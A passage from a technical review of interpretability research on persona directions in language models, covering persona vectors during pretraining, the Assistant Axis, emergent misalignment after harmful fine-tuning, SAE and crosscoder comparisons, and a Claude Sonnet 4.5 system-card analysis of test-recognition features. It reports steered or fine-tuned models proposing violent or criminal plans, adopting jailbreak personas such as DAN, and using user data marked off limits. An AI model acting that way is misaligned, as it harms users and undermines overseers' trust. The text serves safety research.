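Another possibility is that the early evil vector mostly tracks vocabulary. At 21 billion tokens, steering with it on a prompt about Alex's business competitors produced a continuation in which Alex kills and maims. The judge scored it 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence. A direction for violent subject matter, like $u$ in the three-direction toy model, could produce that passage without representing anything about Alex's character. Humour is harder to produce through word choice alone.

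Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran two controls at five checkpoints. One replaced the persona vector with a random direction, and the other shuffled the labels on the text before computing the difference. The real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large as either control. The effects therefore depend on the vector's direction, but the controls can't rule out the vocabulary explanation, because the correctly labelled sets also differ in their use of violent words.

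The average effects were modest. In the final base model, the evil vector raised the mean evil score by 11.2 points from a baseline of 1.5, with a standard deviation of 26.5. The mean and spread would be almost the same if one continuation in seven had risen by 80 points and the rest had not changed, so steering at this strength probably made a minority of continuations very evil and left most unchanged.

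The size of the effect also depended on the judge. People agreed with GPT-4.1-mini in 91% of comparisons, but these were easy cases, each pairing a continuation the model had scored below 20 with one it had scored above 70. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated part of the study with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, the vectors for each trait barely changed, with cosines of at least 0.93 between the two versions, but the scores changed much more. For an evil vector extracted from dialogues and tested on dialogues, the mean score was about 20 with GPT-4.1-mini and 48 with DeepSeek.

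### What a cosine of 0.3 means

The vector from the earliest checkpoint that yielded one had a cosine of about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining. The cosine between two random directions in OLMo-3-7B's 4,096 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.016, so 0.3 is about 19 standard deviations above zero and chance can't explain it.

It is also an angle of 73 degrees. For vectors of length 1, the early vector splits into

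$$v_{\text{early}} = 0.3\,v_{\text{final}} + 0.95\,r$$

where $r$ is perpendicular to the final vector. Only 9% of the early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. Steering with it at $c = 0.5$ moves the activation by 15% of its length along the final direction and by 48% along $r$.

The study contains some more useful baselines than random directions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted the evil vector from dialogues and from short stories at the end of pretraining:

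| What differs between the two vectors | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Judge (descriptions of Alex, evil) | 0.99 |
| Kind of text (descriptions, dialogues or stories, evil) | below 0.5 |
| Checkpoint (earliest usable against final) | about 0.3 |
| Random directions | 0, give or take 0.016 |

In one finished model, extracting the evil vector from a different kind of text changes its direction nearly as much as almost all of pretraining does. But the vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories all steered the model towards evil on one another's test prompts. The evil direction is therefore better understood as a family of directions with overlapping effects, and two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.3 may have more similar effects than one would expect.

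Noise could also explain part of the gap between the early and final vectors. Each vector is an average over a small number of passages, and fewer passages passed the filter at the early checkpoints. The directions the model uses to represent features may also have changed, since weights change far more during pretraining than during fine-tuning. That would lower the cosine similarity even if the feature's function stayed the same.

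Other evidence suggests that the trait itself changed. The share of evil passages that involved sadism grew during pretraining in both OLMo-3 and Apertus-8B. Vectors from neighbouring checkpoints remained similar throughout, and changed most early on. Moskvoretskii and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction persisted while pretraining refined it. But six steps with a cosine of 0.97 each could turn a vector by as much as 84 degrees in total.

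A stricter test of whether the early vector is specific to its trait would compare the early evil vector with the final impolite or humorous vector. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' two-dimensional map of all the vectors, the traits were separate from the start, but evil and impolite moved in parallel and may share part of their representation.

### Steering the post-trained models

The instruct version of OLMo-3-7B went through three stages of post-training: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added vectors from the pretraining checkpoints to the model from each stage. Even vectors from early checkpoints increased the traits in the final instruct model, and those from later checkpoints worked better. They conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses it.

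SFT made the model less responsive to the impolite vector, which fits the polite tone of the SFT examples, but more responsive to the evil vector. Responses to the evil and sycophantic vectors fell only after DPO, and reinforcement learning reduced them slightly further. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that vectors are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models. That could explain the rise after SFT when each model is tested with its own vector, but it can't explain a rise in the transfer test, where every vector came from the base model.

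The volume metaphor also doesn't quite match the measurement. If post-training only turned a trait down, the earlier layers would write less along $v$, but the later layers would respond to an injected vector as before. In the toy model, where the score is $s = v^\top h$, adding $3v$ raises the score by 3 however much the earlier layers write. A weaker response after DPO therefore suggests that the later layers use the direction differently, or that something else now counteracts it. The response could also be weaker because the starting point is lower, if the trait only shows above a threshold. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' measurements of the response to injected vectors don't distinguish between these explanations.

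The second model, Apertus-8B, is multilingual and has different training data and a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). Persona vectors already worked at its earliest public checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining. This agrees with the OLMo-3 result, but the checkpoint comes too late to confirm an onset at 0.22%. Vectors from early checkpoints generally steered the instruct version too, and for most traits post-training suppressed them less than in OLMo-3.

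The exception was the evil trait, for which vectors extracted before 13 trillion of the roughly 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus instruct model. Steering was weaker than in OLMo-3 ($c$ was 0.3 instead of 0.55), which may account for some of the difference, but the early evil directions still did not reliably carry over to the post-trained model.

### Looking for the assistant in base models

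Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction for the Assistant itself, rather than for a trait any character can have, such as evil or rudeness. They had three instruction-tuned models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the leading direction had consultants and reviewers at one end and characters such as bards and ghosts at the other. The models' default behaviour was near the extreme of the consultant end.

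Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the mean activation during default behaviour minus the mean of the role vectors. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the leading direction was above 0.71 in every model. Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to stop identifying as AIs. One model, prompted to act as an economist, wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant end reduced harmful answers to prompts designed to make the models adopt a harmful role.

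In one of two tests for the axis in base models, Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the instruct model's role-play answers and repeated their analysis. The leading directions were nearly identical to the instruct model's, which they take as a sign that the base model probably already had them. But the base model was only reading the answers, and both models would register the different words that a consultant and a ghost use. The result shows that the base model can tell the characters apart, but not that it would organise its own writing around the same axis.

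Steering is a better test of what the direction does. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models. The base models completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as" 400 times at each steering strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the completions into categories. When steered towards the Assistant end, the models described more speakers who were therapists or consultants and fewer who had a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described the speakers as more friendly, kind and helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious as well, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

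In the base models, then, the direction promoted a helpful human professional. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly draws on such characters from pretraining, and that post-training added associations such as being an AI. This is closer to repurposing than to pure selection, because the old direction gained a new meaning. Marks and colleagues go further and say that the same axis exists in the base models. But the axis used for steering came from the instruct models, and for Llama the steering result is the only evidence that the base model has it.

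### An inherited direction may not be the whole mechanism

Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue from their transfer results that post-training inherits persona directions and does not rebuild them. The results show that the base and instruct models share directions that affect a trait, but not whether the instruct model's own expression of the trait depends on those directions.

The two can differ in the version of the toy model where fine-tuning adds the new direction $w$. Adding $3v$ to the cake request still causes a refusal there, so the old direction transfers. But on the nerve agent request, $v$ contributes only 0.5 of the score of 1.5 and $w$ contributes the rest, so removing $v$ would lower the score by only a third. The equivalent experiment in a real model is to ablate the base model's persona vector in the instruct model and compare the result with ablating the instruct model's own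 vector.

The choice of traits also limits the conclusion, because developers usually try to remove evil, sycophantic and impolite behaviour. An inherited direction for evil does not show how post-training suppresses the trait, and the weaker response after DPO could reflect a mechanism that the base model lacked. Traits that post-training adds, such as a model describing itself as an AI or refusing in a particular style, would be a harder test of the persona selection model.

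Marks and colleagues caution that their own evidence could overstate how often post-training reuses features, because representations from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones that post-training builds. Persona vectors extracted from base models have the same bias. The method can only extract a trait that the base model can already express in fluent text, so it can't find a trait that post-training introduced.

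## Misaligned-persona features before and after harmful fine-tuning

Post-training usually suppresses harmful traits, but a small amount of further fine-tuning can bring them out again. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Broadly harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples is called emergent misalignment. The training data contains very little of this behaviour, so the rest may come from features the model already had.

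In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice in the same domains did not have this effect. The effect also appeared in a "helpful-only" GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, so harmful fine-tuning does more than undo safety training.

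### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues expected the representations behind this behaviour to form during pretraining, so they trained an SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, using middle-layer activations on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. The SAE has 2.1 million latents and keeps only the 64 most active for each token, instead of penalising activity as the standard loss does. They then froze the SAE and ran it on the post-trained GPT-4o, before and after harmful fine-tuning.

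Their evaluation used 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent $k$ they computed

$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\bar z_k^{\,\text{after}}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_x\left[\bar z_k^{\,\text{before}}(x)\right]$$

where $\bar z_k(x)$ is the latent's activation averaged over the tokens of the conversation for prompt $x$. They averaged this difference over nine misaligned models and numbered the latents by the size of the increase. Latent 10 is therefore the latent with the tenth-largest increase.

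An increase in a latent's activation after harmful fine-tuning shows only a correlation with misalignment, so "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" steered GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation increased most. The paper added the latent's decoder vector at every token, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation vector, and kept the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment. For each of those, it tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest that left no more than 10% of responses incoherent. Ten latents produced strong misalignment within that limit. One represents a "toxic persona", six involve sarcasm, understatement or mockery, and three involve fiction or first-person narrative.

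The 44 prompts had been chosen because they reveal the behaviour, and an auditor looking for unknown problems would not have such prompts. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. Latent 10 ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000.

### What the toxic persona latent does

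In pretraining-style text, latent 10 activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In one of the passages that activate it most, two wartime German airmen joke about firing on mansions. In chat data, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards), especially those that tell the assistant to play an unrestricted character. The latent's peak activation separates these persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96 and from other kinds of jailbreak with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

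Steering with the latent made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. When asked which historical events it would change, it proposed enslaving and executing far more of North America's native population. The misaligned models became less misaligned when Wang and colleagues subtracted the latent's direction from the models' activations. The other nine latents also increased misalignment when added and reduced it when subtracted. The increase in latent 10's activation alone separated every misaligned fine-tuned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

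The output tokens the direction promotes most include words for killing, attacks and executions, so it could be tracking violent vocabulary, as the early evil vector from pretraining might. But vocabulary would not easily explain why it responds more to persona jailbreaks than to other jailbreaks, or why its highest activations often fall on tokens with no obvious connection to harm.

Wang and colleagues also tested why training would activate the latent. They steered the original GPT-4o with latent 10 and measured its prediction loss on the fine-tuning data. The loss fell on every incorrect-advice dataset and rose on almost every correct one, so activating the latent alone lowers the training loss on incorrect advice. Their explanation, which resembles the persona selection model, is that a malicious character learned in pretraining makes bad advice more likely. Fine-tuning on bad advice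 therefore activates that character, which also brings out its other behaviour.

They describe this as amplification, though under a stricter definition it could be repurposing. In pretraining text, latent 10 is associated with villains and offensive speech, but after fine-tuning it is more active when a user asks an innocent question. The 44 prompts and the fine-tuning data all consist of conversations with an assistant, so measurements on them can't show whether latent 10 became more active on every kind of text or only when the assistant answers a user.

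Latent 10's activation also rises before misaligned behaviour appears. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, it rose with as little as 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and at 75% for code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests also raised the latent's activation and left the score on the 44 prompts at zero, though the model became more deceptive in other tests. The score probably changes only after the activation passes some threshold, so it can miss a change in the representation.

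Reversing the misalignment took little training. In a model misaligned by insecure code, 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, and latent 10 fell but did not return to its original level. This quick reversal fits the idea that fine-tuning had mainly changed how active existing features were.

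### The argument from reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the harmful examples come from another model prompted to be wrong. Their tone and wording could carry traces of general malice, which the fine-tuned model might copy. In that case, the misalignment would come from the fine-tuning data, and the starting model would not need to already have a misaligned persona.

Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, which provides scores but no example responses to copy. They trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and a helpful-only version of it in four domains, using a grader that rewarded either inaccurate or accurate responses. Models rewarded for inaccuracy became increasingly misaligned on unrelated prompts. Later checkpoints also became less coherent, so the researchers evaluated the latest checkpoint with less than 5% incoherent responses and less than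 15% by a looser measure of incoherence. They still found significant misalignment in many domains. They concluded that general misalignment is "easy to specify" and suggested that training may use a representation the model already has.

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per response, while a written example of 200 tokens can carry hundreds. But rewards over thousands of responses add up, and nobody knows how many bits it would take to build a malicious character from nothing. The stronger part of the argument is that reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model already produces at some rate. The starting model must therefore have been able to produce the harmful behaviour, either at the outset or after small steps. The helpful-only starting model became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one under reinforcement learning, but not under supervised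 fine-tuning.

This evidence concerns behaviour, and a model may be able to produce a behaviour without relying on a single pre-existing direction. The SAE comparison covered GPT-4o, so the evidence about o3-mini's internal state comes from its chains of thought (the working it writes before answering). Models rewarded for incorrect answers referred to personas other than ChatGPT on many more prompts than models rewarded for correct ones. These personas included "AntiGPT" and "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a well-known jailbreak persona. DAN predates this training, so the model learned at least that character from text it had seen earlier.

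### Replication on open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four models with public weights. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, with 5,400 examples per domain, and fine-tuned other copies on good advice from the same domain. Subtracting the activations of the second group removes changes that come from the subject matter, such as a latent that becomes more active because the model was trained on a lot of medical text.

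Harmful fine-tuning led to misaligned answers in 17% to 35% of samples, depending on the model and domain. Good advice led to at most 0.4%. For each domain, the researchers took the 200 latents that rose most and used their descriptions to choose candidates by hand, favouring those that concerned jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. They then steered the aligned models with these latents, under the same 10% limit on incoherence:

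| Model | Latents tested | Latents that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 24.6% |

These fine-tuning figures come from the paper's summary. The full results include higher rates for Llama (27.1%) and Qwen (26.7%), both in security models that exceeded the incoherence limit. Steering therefore produced clearly higher rates than fine-tuning only in the two Gemma models.

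The latent behind the 62% figure activates on requests to put an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode. Steering with it made Gemma 3 call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans, sometimes with a disclaimer that they were hypothetical. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered each model with 50 random latents from the same pool of strongly shifted latents. The best coherent misalignment rate averaged 0.06% to 0.2% for the random latents and 2.2% to 4.6% for the selected ones. These averages cover Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, but not Gemma 3, the model with the largest effect.

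The amount by which fine-tuning raised a latent did not predict how well the latent worked for steering. A latent's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict whether suppressing it would reduce misalignment. Suppressing the latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not re-align the misaligned models across domains. Subtracting Gemma 3's strongest latent lowered misalignment from 35% to 5% in the medical model, but only from 25% to 16% in the legal one.

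Restoring latents that harmful fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. When the researchers increased the activation of a latent for the assistant's claims about its role, the share of misaligned answers from Llama's medical model fell from 22.9% to 1.7%. A stronger villain persona doesn't fully explain the misalignment, because harmful fine-tuning had also weakened features for being an assistant.

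Vetter and colleagues conclude that the persona features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, and their steering experiments support this. But all four starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so a feature for requests to jailbreak an assistant could have formed, or acquired its meaning, during earlier post-training. The evidence that a feature comes from pretraining is stronger for GPT-4o, where the researchers trained the SAE on the base model's activations.

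### The features and web text

Vetter and colleagues searched one million web documents for text that activates the features, to see whether the features came from pretraining. The developers of the four models have not published their pretraining data, so the documents came from an open corpus that probably resembles it. The researchers sampled evenly across 24 topics and ranked the documents by average activation for each of 23 latents that had caused misalignment.

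The top 1,000 documents for each latent had recurring themes. Some latents activated on fictional villains, and others on coercive control or violence presented as self-defence. The sarcasm latents activated on irony and mockery across very different subjects. These themes show what kinds of text might have shaped the features, but not that any document helped to create them, because a feature formed during post-training could also activate on villains in web text.

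Vetter and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the documents its own latents had selected. The targeted latent rose in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of those it was among the 200 that rose most. Human-written documents did not reliably produce emergent misalignment. Even after GPT-4o-mini cleaned up the documents and a language model wrote a matching user prompt for each, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent 32% of the time.

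Synthetic answers worked better. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write a new question and answer based on each document, then trained on 1,000 of these pairs. Misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with 9.6% of responses incoherent. Pairs based on random documents produced only 4.0% misalignment, so the selected content mattered as well as the format. The method also worked across models, with Gemma 2 reaching 10.8% when trained on pairs based on documents from Gemma 3's latent.

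Amplification alone does not easily explain these results. Fine-tuning on raw villain text raised the villain latents but did not make the assistant behave like a villain. Vetter and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning may connect a persona from pretraining to the assistant role, which would count as repurposing. They did not test human-written questions and answers on the same content, so they note that the difference could also come from some property of machine-written text.

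### Shared directions and shared attention heads

If several harmful datasets activate the same persona, models fine-tuned on them should change in similar ways. Wang and colleagues describe a test of this from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo and colleagues, 2025). Soligo and colleagues subtracted a misaligned model's average activations on aligned responses from its average activations on misaligned responses. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned. Ablating the vector from many other misaligned models, which had been fine-tuned separately, made them more aligned. Soligo and colleagues also found vectors for specific kinds of misalignment.

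The first result, backward transfer, matches the pattern of an old feature that has become stronger or gained new triggers. In the second, separate training runs arrive at overlapping directions. This would be likely if the starting model already had a suitable direction and each run used it. It could also happen if the datasets shared something, such as the style of the model that wrote them, that pushed each copy towards the same new direction. Every copy starts from the same weights, so identical pressures would tend to change them in similar ways.

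In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the shared direction also has a shared source. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous extreme-sports recommendations. For each copy, they computed a misalignment direction at layer 23 from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned responses, then searched for the attention heads that write along it. A head is one of the parallel units in an attention block, and this model has 16 per layer.

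They replaced one head at a time. While the original model processed a prompt, they swapped in the output that the same head produced in the fine-tuned model and left everything else to run as normal. If $h$ is the resulting activation at the last prompt token and $\hat v$ is the misalignment direction, the head's score is the change in their cosine:

$$R(\text{head}) = \cos(h_{\text{swapped}}, \hat v) - \cos(h_{\text{original}}, \hat v)$$

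All 368 heads before layer 23 were scored in each copy. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, ranked in the top five in all three copies. If each top five were drawn at random, we would expect $368 \times (5/368)^3$, or about 0.001, heads to appear in all three. This baseline makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because heads close to the measured layer may score highly in any fine-tuned model. All three directions also came from the same response pairs, which the medical model had written. Still, the overlap extended well beyond the top heads, and every pair of models shared seven of their top ten.

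To test whether the heads affect behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir made the opposite substitution. As each fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the output of its top five heads with the original model's output. The control replaced random heads from the same layers:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
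| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the heads removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the finance and sports models and about 40% in the medical model, where random replacement also removed some. The remaining misalignment must depend on other components. Coherence did not fall, so the improvement did not come from the intervention damaging the models. Each figure comes from only nine prompts, with 16 answers per prompt.

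In another test, Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another and measured the second model's preference between fixed pairs of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the copied output recovered 0.59 to 1.19 times the effect of the second model's own heads, where 1 would be a perfect substitute. They conclude that the heads are partly interchangeable but don't claim to have found a complete circuit.

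The answer to Haseeb and Tahir's question is therefore a qualified yes for these three models. The result is less informative about whether the mechanism is new. These heads all existed in the starting model, and a head can produce a new output either because fine-tuning changed its weights or because earlier layers now give it different input. Their method does not separate these causes. They also did not test other architectures or repeat the training with other random seeds.

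### What a pretraining dictionary can miss

Wang and colleagues' method is biased towards finding amplification. Like Chopra, they used a frozen SAE, so a feature built by fine-tuning could appear in the ranking only through existing latents that overlap with it.

Suppose fine-tuning adds a new direction at strength 10, and its cosine with the direction of the toxic persona latent (latent 10) is 0.4. The projection onto the latent's direction would rise by 4, which could be enough to move the latent to the top of the ranking. Steering with the latent would still work in the original model, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model could cancel enough of the change to reduce misalignment. Yet 84% of the squared length of the change would lie outside the latent's direction, so the latent could pass the ranking test and both steering tests even if most of what fine-tuning added were new.

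Wang and colleagues' appendix gives the SAE's size, sparsity and training settings but, like Chopra's study, does not include a comparison of its reconstruction error before and after fine-tuning. They argue that a short fine-tuning run should leave the representations similar enough for a standard SAE, and they suggest tools such as crosscoders for longer training. Vetter and colleagues state the limitation more directly, writing that their method "only identifies which existing features are amplified or suppressed".

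Some of the behaviour also remains unexplained. Wang and colleagues measured how often each misaligned model gave illegal recommendations, factual errors and other kinds of harmful response. Steering with any one of the ten latents did not reproduce any model's mix of harmful responses. For example, steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with the sarcasm latents could increase factual errors. A combination of latents might reproduce these mixes, but the researchers steered with only one at a time.

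Wang and colleagues also found misaligned answers without much activity in latent 10, the toxic persona latent. Fine-tuning GPT-4o for 5 to 10 steps on some human-written datasets, including harmless ones, made its answers slightly incoherent and sometimes harmful. They think this is probably a different effect, because the harmful answers tracked incoherence and were less malicious than those from synthetic data. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that the toxic persona latent accounts for only one route to harmful answers.

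A better test of whether fine-tuning uses the old features is to stop it from strengthening them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They first used a similar search to find latents that could cause misalignment in the starting model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then repeated the harmful fine-tuning with an added penalty. If $\mathcal{K}^+$ contains the latents that rise with misalignment and $\mathcal{K}^-$ those that fall, the penalty is

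$$L_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}^+} \text{ReLU}\left(z_k - z_k^{\text{start}}\right)^2 + \sum_{k \in \mathcal{K}^-} \text{ReLU}\left(z_k^{\text{start}} - z_k\right)^2\right]$$

where $z_k$ is a latent's activation in the model in training and $z_k^{\text{start}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the starting model on the same tokens. If a latent in $\mathcal{K}^+$ rises from 2 to 3, the penalty is 1. If it falls from 2 to 1, the penalty is zero. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{block}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the block.

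Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose the latents from a model fine-tuned on bad financial advice and used the same set in six other domains. With $\lambda = 13{,}000$, misalignment on unrelated prompts fell by 93% on average. Incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points, and the models became about 4% worse at their training task of giving bad advice in one domain. This suggests that fine-tuning normally produces broad misalignment through these existing latents, which steering alone could not show.

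With much longer training, misalignment returned even though the penalty was still in place. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found evidence consistent with the model using other features or other layers. Evidence that the model bypassed the blocked latents does not show whether it used old features that the penalty did not cover or new ones built by the longer training. Old features are a possibility because Wang and colleagues found ten latents that could cause misalignment in GPT-4o.

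### Comparing checkpoints of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has used the same kind of comparison on the full post-training of a commercial model. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety-testing report that accompanied the model, describes an SAE trained on the middle layer of a snapshot from partway through post-training. The researchers first checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, the check missing from the GPT-4o study, and then compared an early post-training snapshot with the final model.

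Two of the features whose activation fell most on tests for misaligned behaviour resemble the toxic persona latent. One activates on text from mystical-sounding and often harmful AI personas, and the other on jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic interprets the decline as a sign that alignment really improved, with post-training inhibiting alternative personas. In the GPT-4o and open-weight experiments, harmful fine-tuning increased the activation of similar features.

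Other features became more active on the tests, which place the model in invented situations that tempt it to misbehave. Some of the largest increases were in features for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. In one set of tests, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about being tested could not have caused the increase there. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that this recognition then became more salient.

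Steering against the fake-content feature made the model more likely to misbehave. In one example, it trained a classifier on user data clearly marked as off limits, which it had refused to do without steering. In 1,000 responses from the early snapshot, however, natural variation in the four selected features predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance when the model did not mention being tested. Anthropic concludes that these features explain a small part of the variation in misaligned behaviour.

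On documents resembling pretraining text, feature activations barely changed between the snapshots. On ordinary chat prompts they changed a lot, but mostly in features for the format of a conversation. This looks more like features starting to activate on new inputs than like a uniform increase in strength. It may also reflect the choice of snapshots, since both come from post-training and the SAE was trained on a third snapshot from the same stage. The SAE could therefore include features built early in post-training, which the comparison would treat as existing features whose activation had changed. A large amount of new content is unlikely because the reconstruction error stayed stable, but that error is an average and could miss rare new features.

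## Crosscoder comparisons of base and chat models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one model, like those used on GPT-4o and Claude, is poorly suited to describing another. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it is a single sparse dictionary trained on both models at once. It can learn latents specific to the base model, specific to the chat model, or shared by both.

### One dictionary, two decoders

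Researchers run the same text through both models and record each token's activations at the same layer, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder combines them into a single activation for each latent $j$:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

The decoder rebuilds both models' activations from these shared latent activations, but each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model:

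$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

In the original version, which researchers call the L1 crosscoder, training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty on active latents:

$$L = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

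If only the chat model uses a concept, a base decoder vector for it adds to the penalty and doesn't improve the reconstruction, so training should shrink that vector to zero. The relative decoder norm measures how far this has gone:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

A latent's relative norm difference is 1 when its base decoder vector is zero, 0 when its chat decoder vector is zero, and 0.5 when the two have the same length. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if this value is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

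Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. They found latents whose decoder vector was close to zero in either the base model or the chat model. The hypothesis was that the chat-only latents, those with a near-zero decoder vector in the base model, were concepts that fine-tuning had introduced. If so, counting them would come close to answering whether fine-tuning builds new features.

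### Why the penalty produces exclusive latents

Part of the separation into exclusive and shared latents comes from the penalty, which adds the lengths of a latent's two decoder vectors. Suppose the chat vector has length 1 and the base vector has length 0.1. Shortening the base vector to 0.09 lowers the sum by 0.01, but it would lower the joint length of the two vectors, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2}$, by less than 0.001. A penalty on the sum therefore pushes a short vector towards zero much more strongly than a penalty on the joint length would.

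*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) says that a key design choice is for the sparsity penalty to sum the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors in the two models. This encourages features exclusive to one model, which the paper says a single joint length does not produce. The paper is a follow-up to the original crosscoder work and asks readers to treat its results as preliminary.

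Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a crosscoder to compare a base model similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned to be helpful but not to refuse. Latents exclusive to one model activated about ten times as often as latents shared by both, and many of the exclusive latents responded to apparently unrelated contexts. To find out why, they generated synthetic activations from a known list of features. Exclusive and shared latents activated equally often when the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 features, but exclusive latents activated more often when it had 1,024 latents for 700 features.

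The proposed explanation is that shared and exclusive features compete for a limited number of latents. A shared latent is penalized for two decoder vectors but reduces two reconstruction errors, so it lowers the loss twice as much as an exclusive latent. When latents are scarce, the crosscoder keeps an exclusive latent only if it covers many contexts, which makes it hard to interpret. Dictionaries for real models always have too few latents, so a rare feature that only the chat model has could easily be left without one.

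The two models also had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, which seems odd if fine-tuning mainly adds features. The interpretable ones were similar too, and both sets included latents for chatbot behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier suggested that fine-tuning may have adjusted chatbot features the base model already had. For example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and the fine-tuned model might have a similar feature that also depends on what the user asked.

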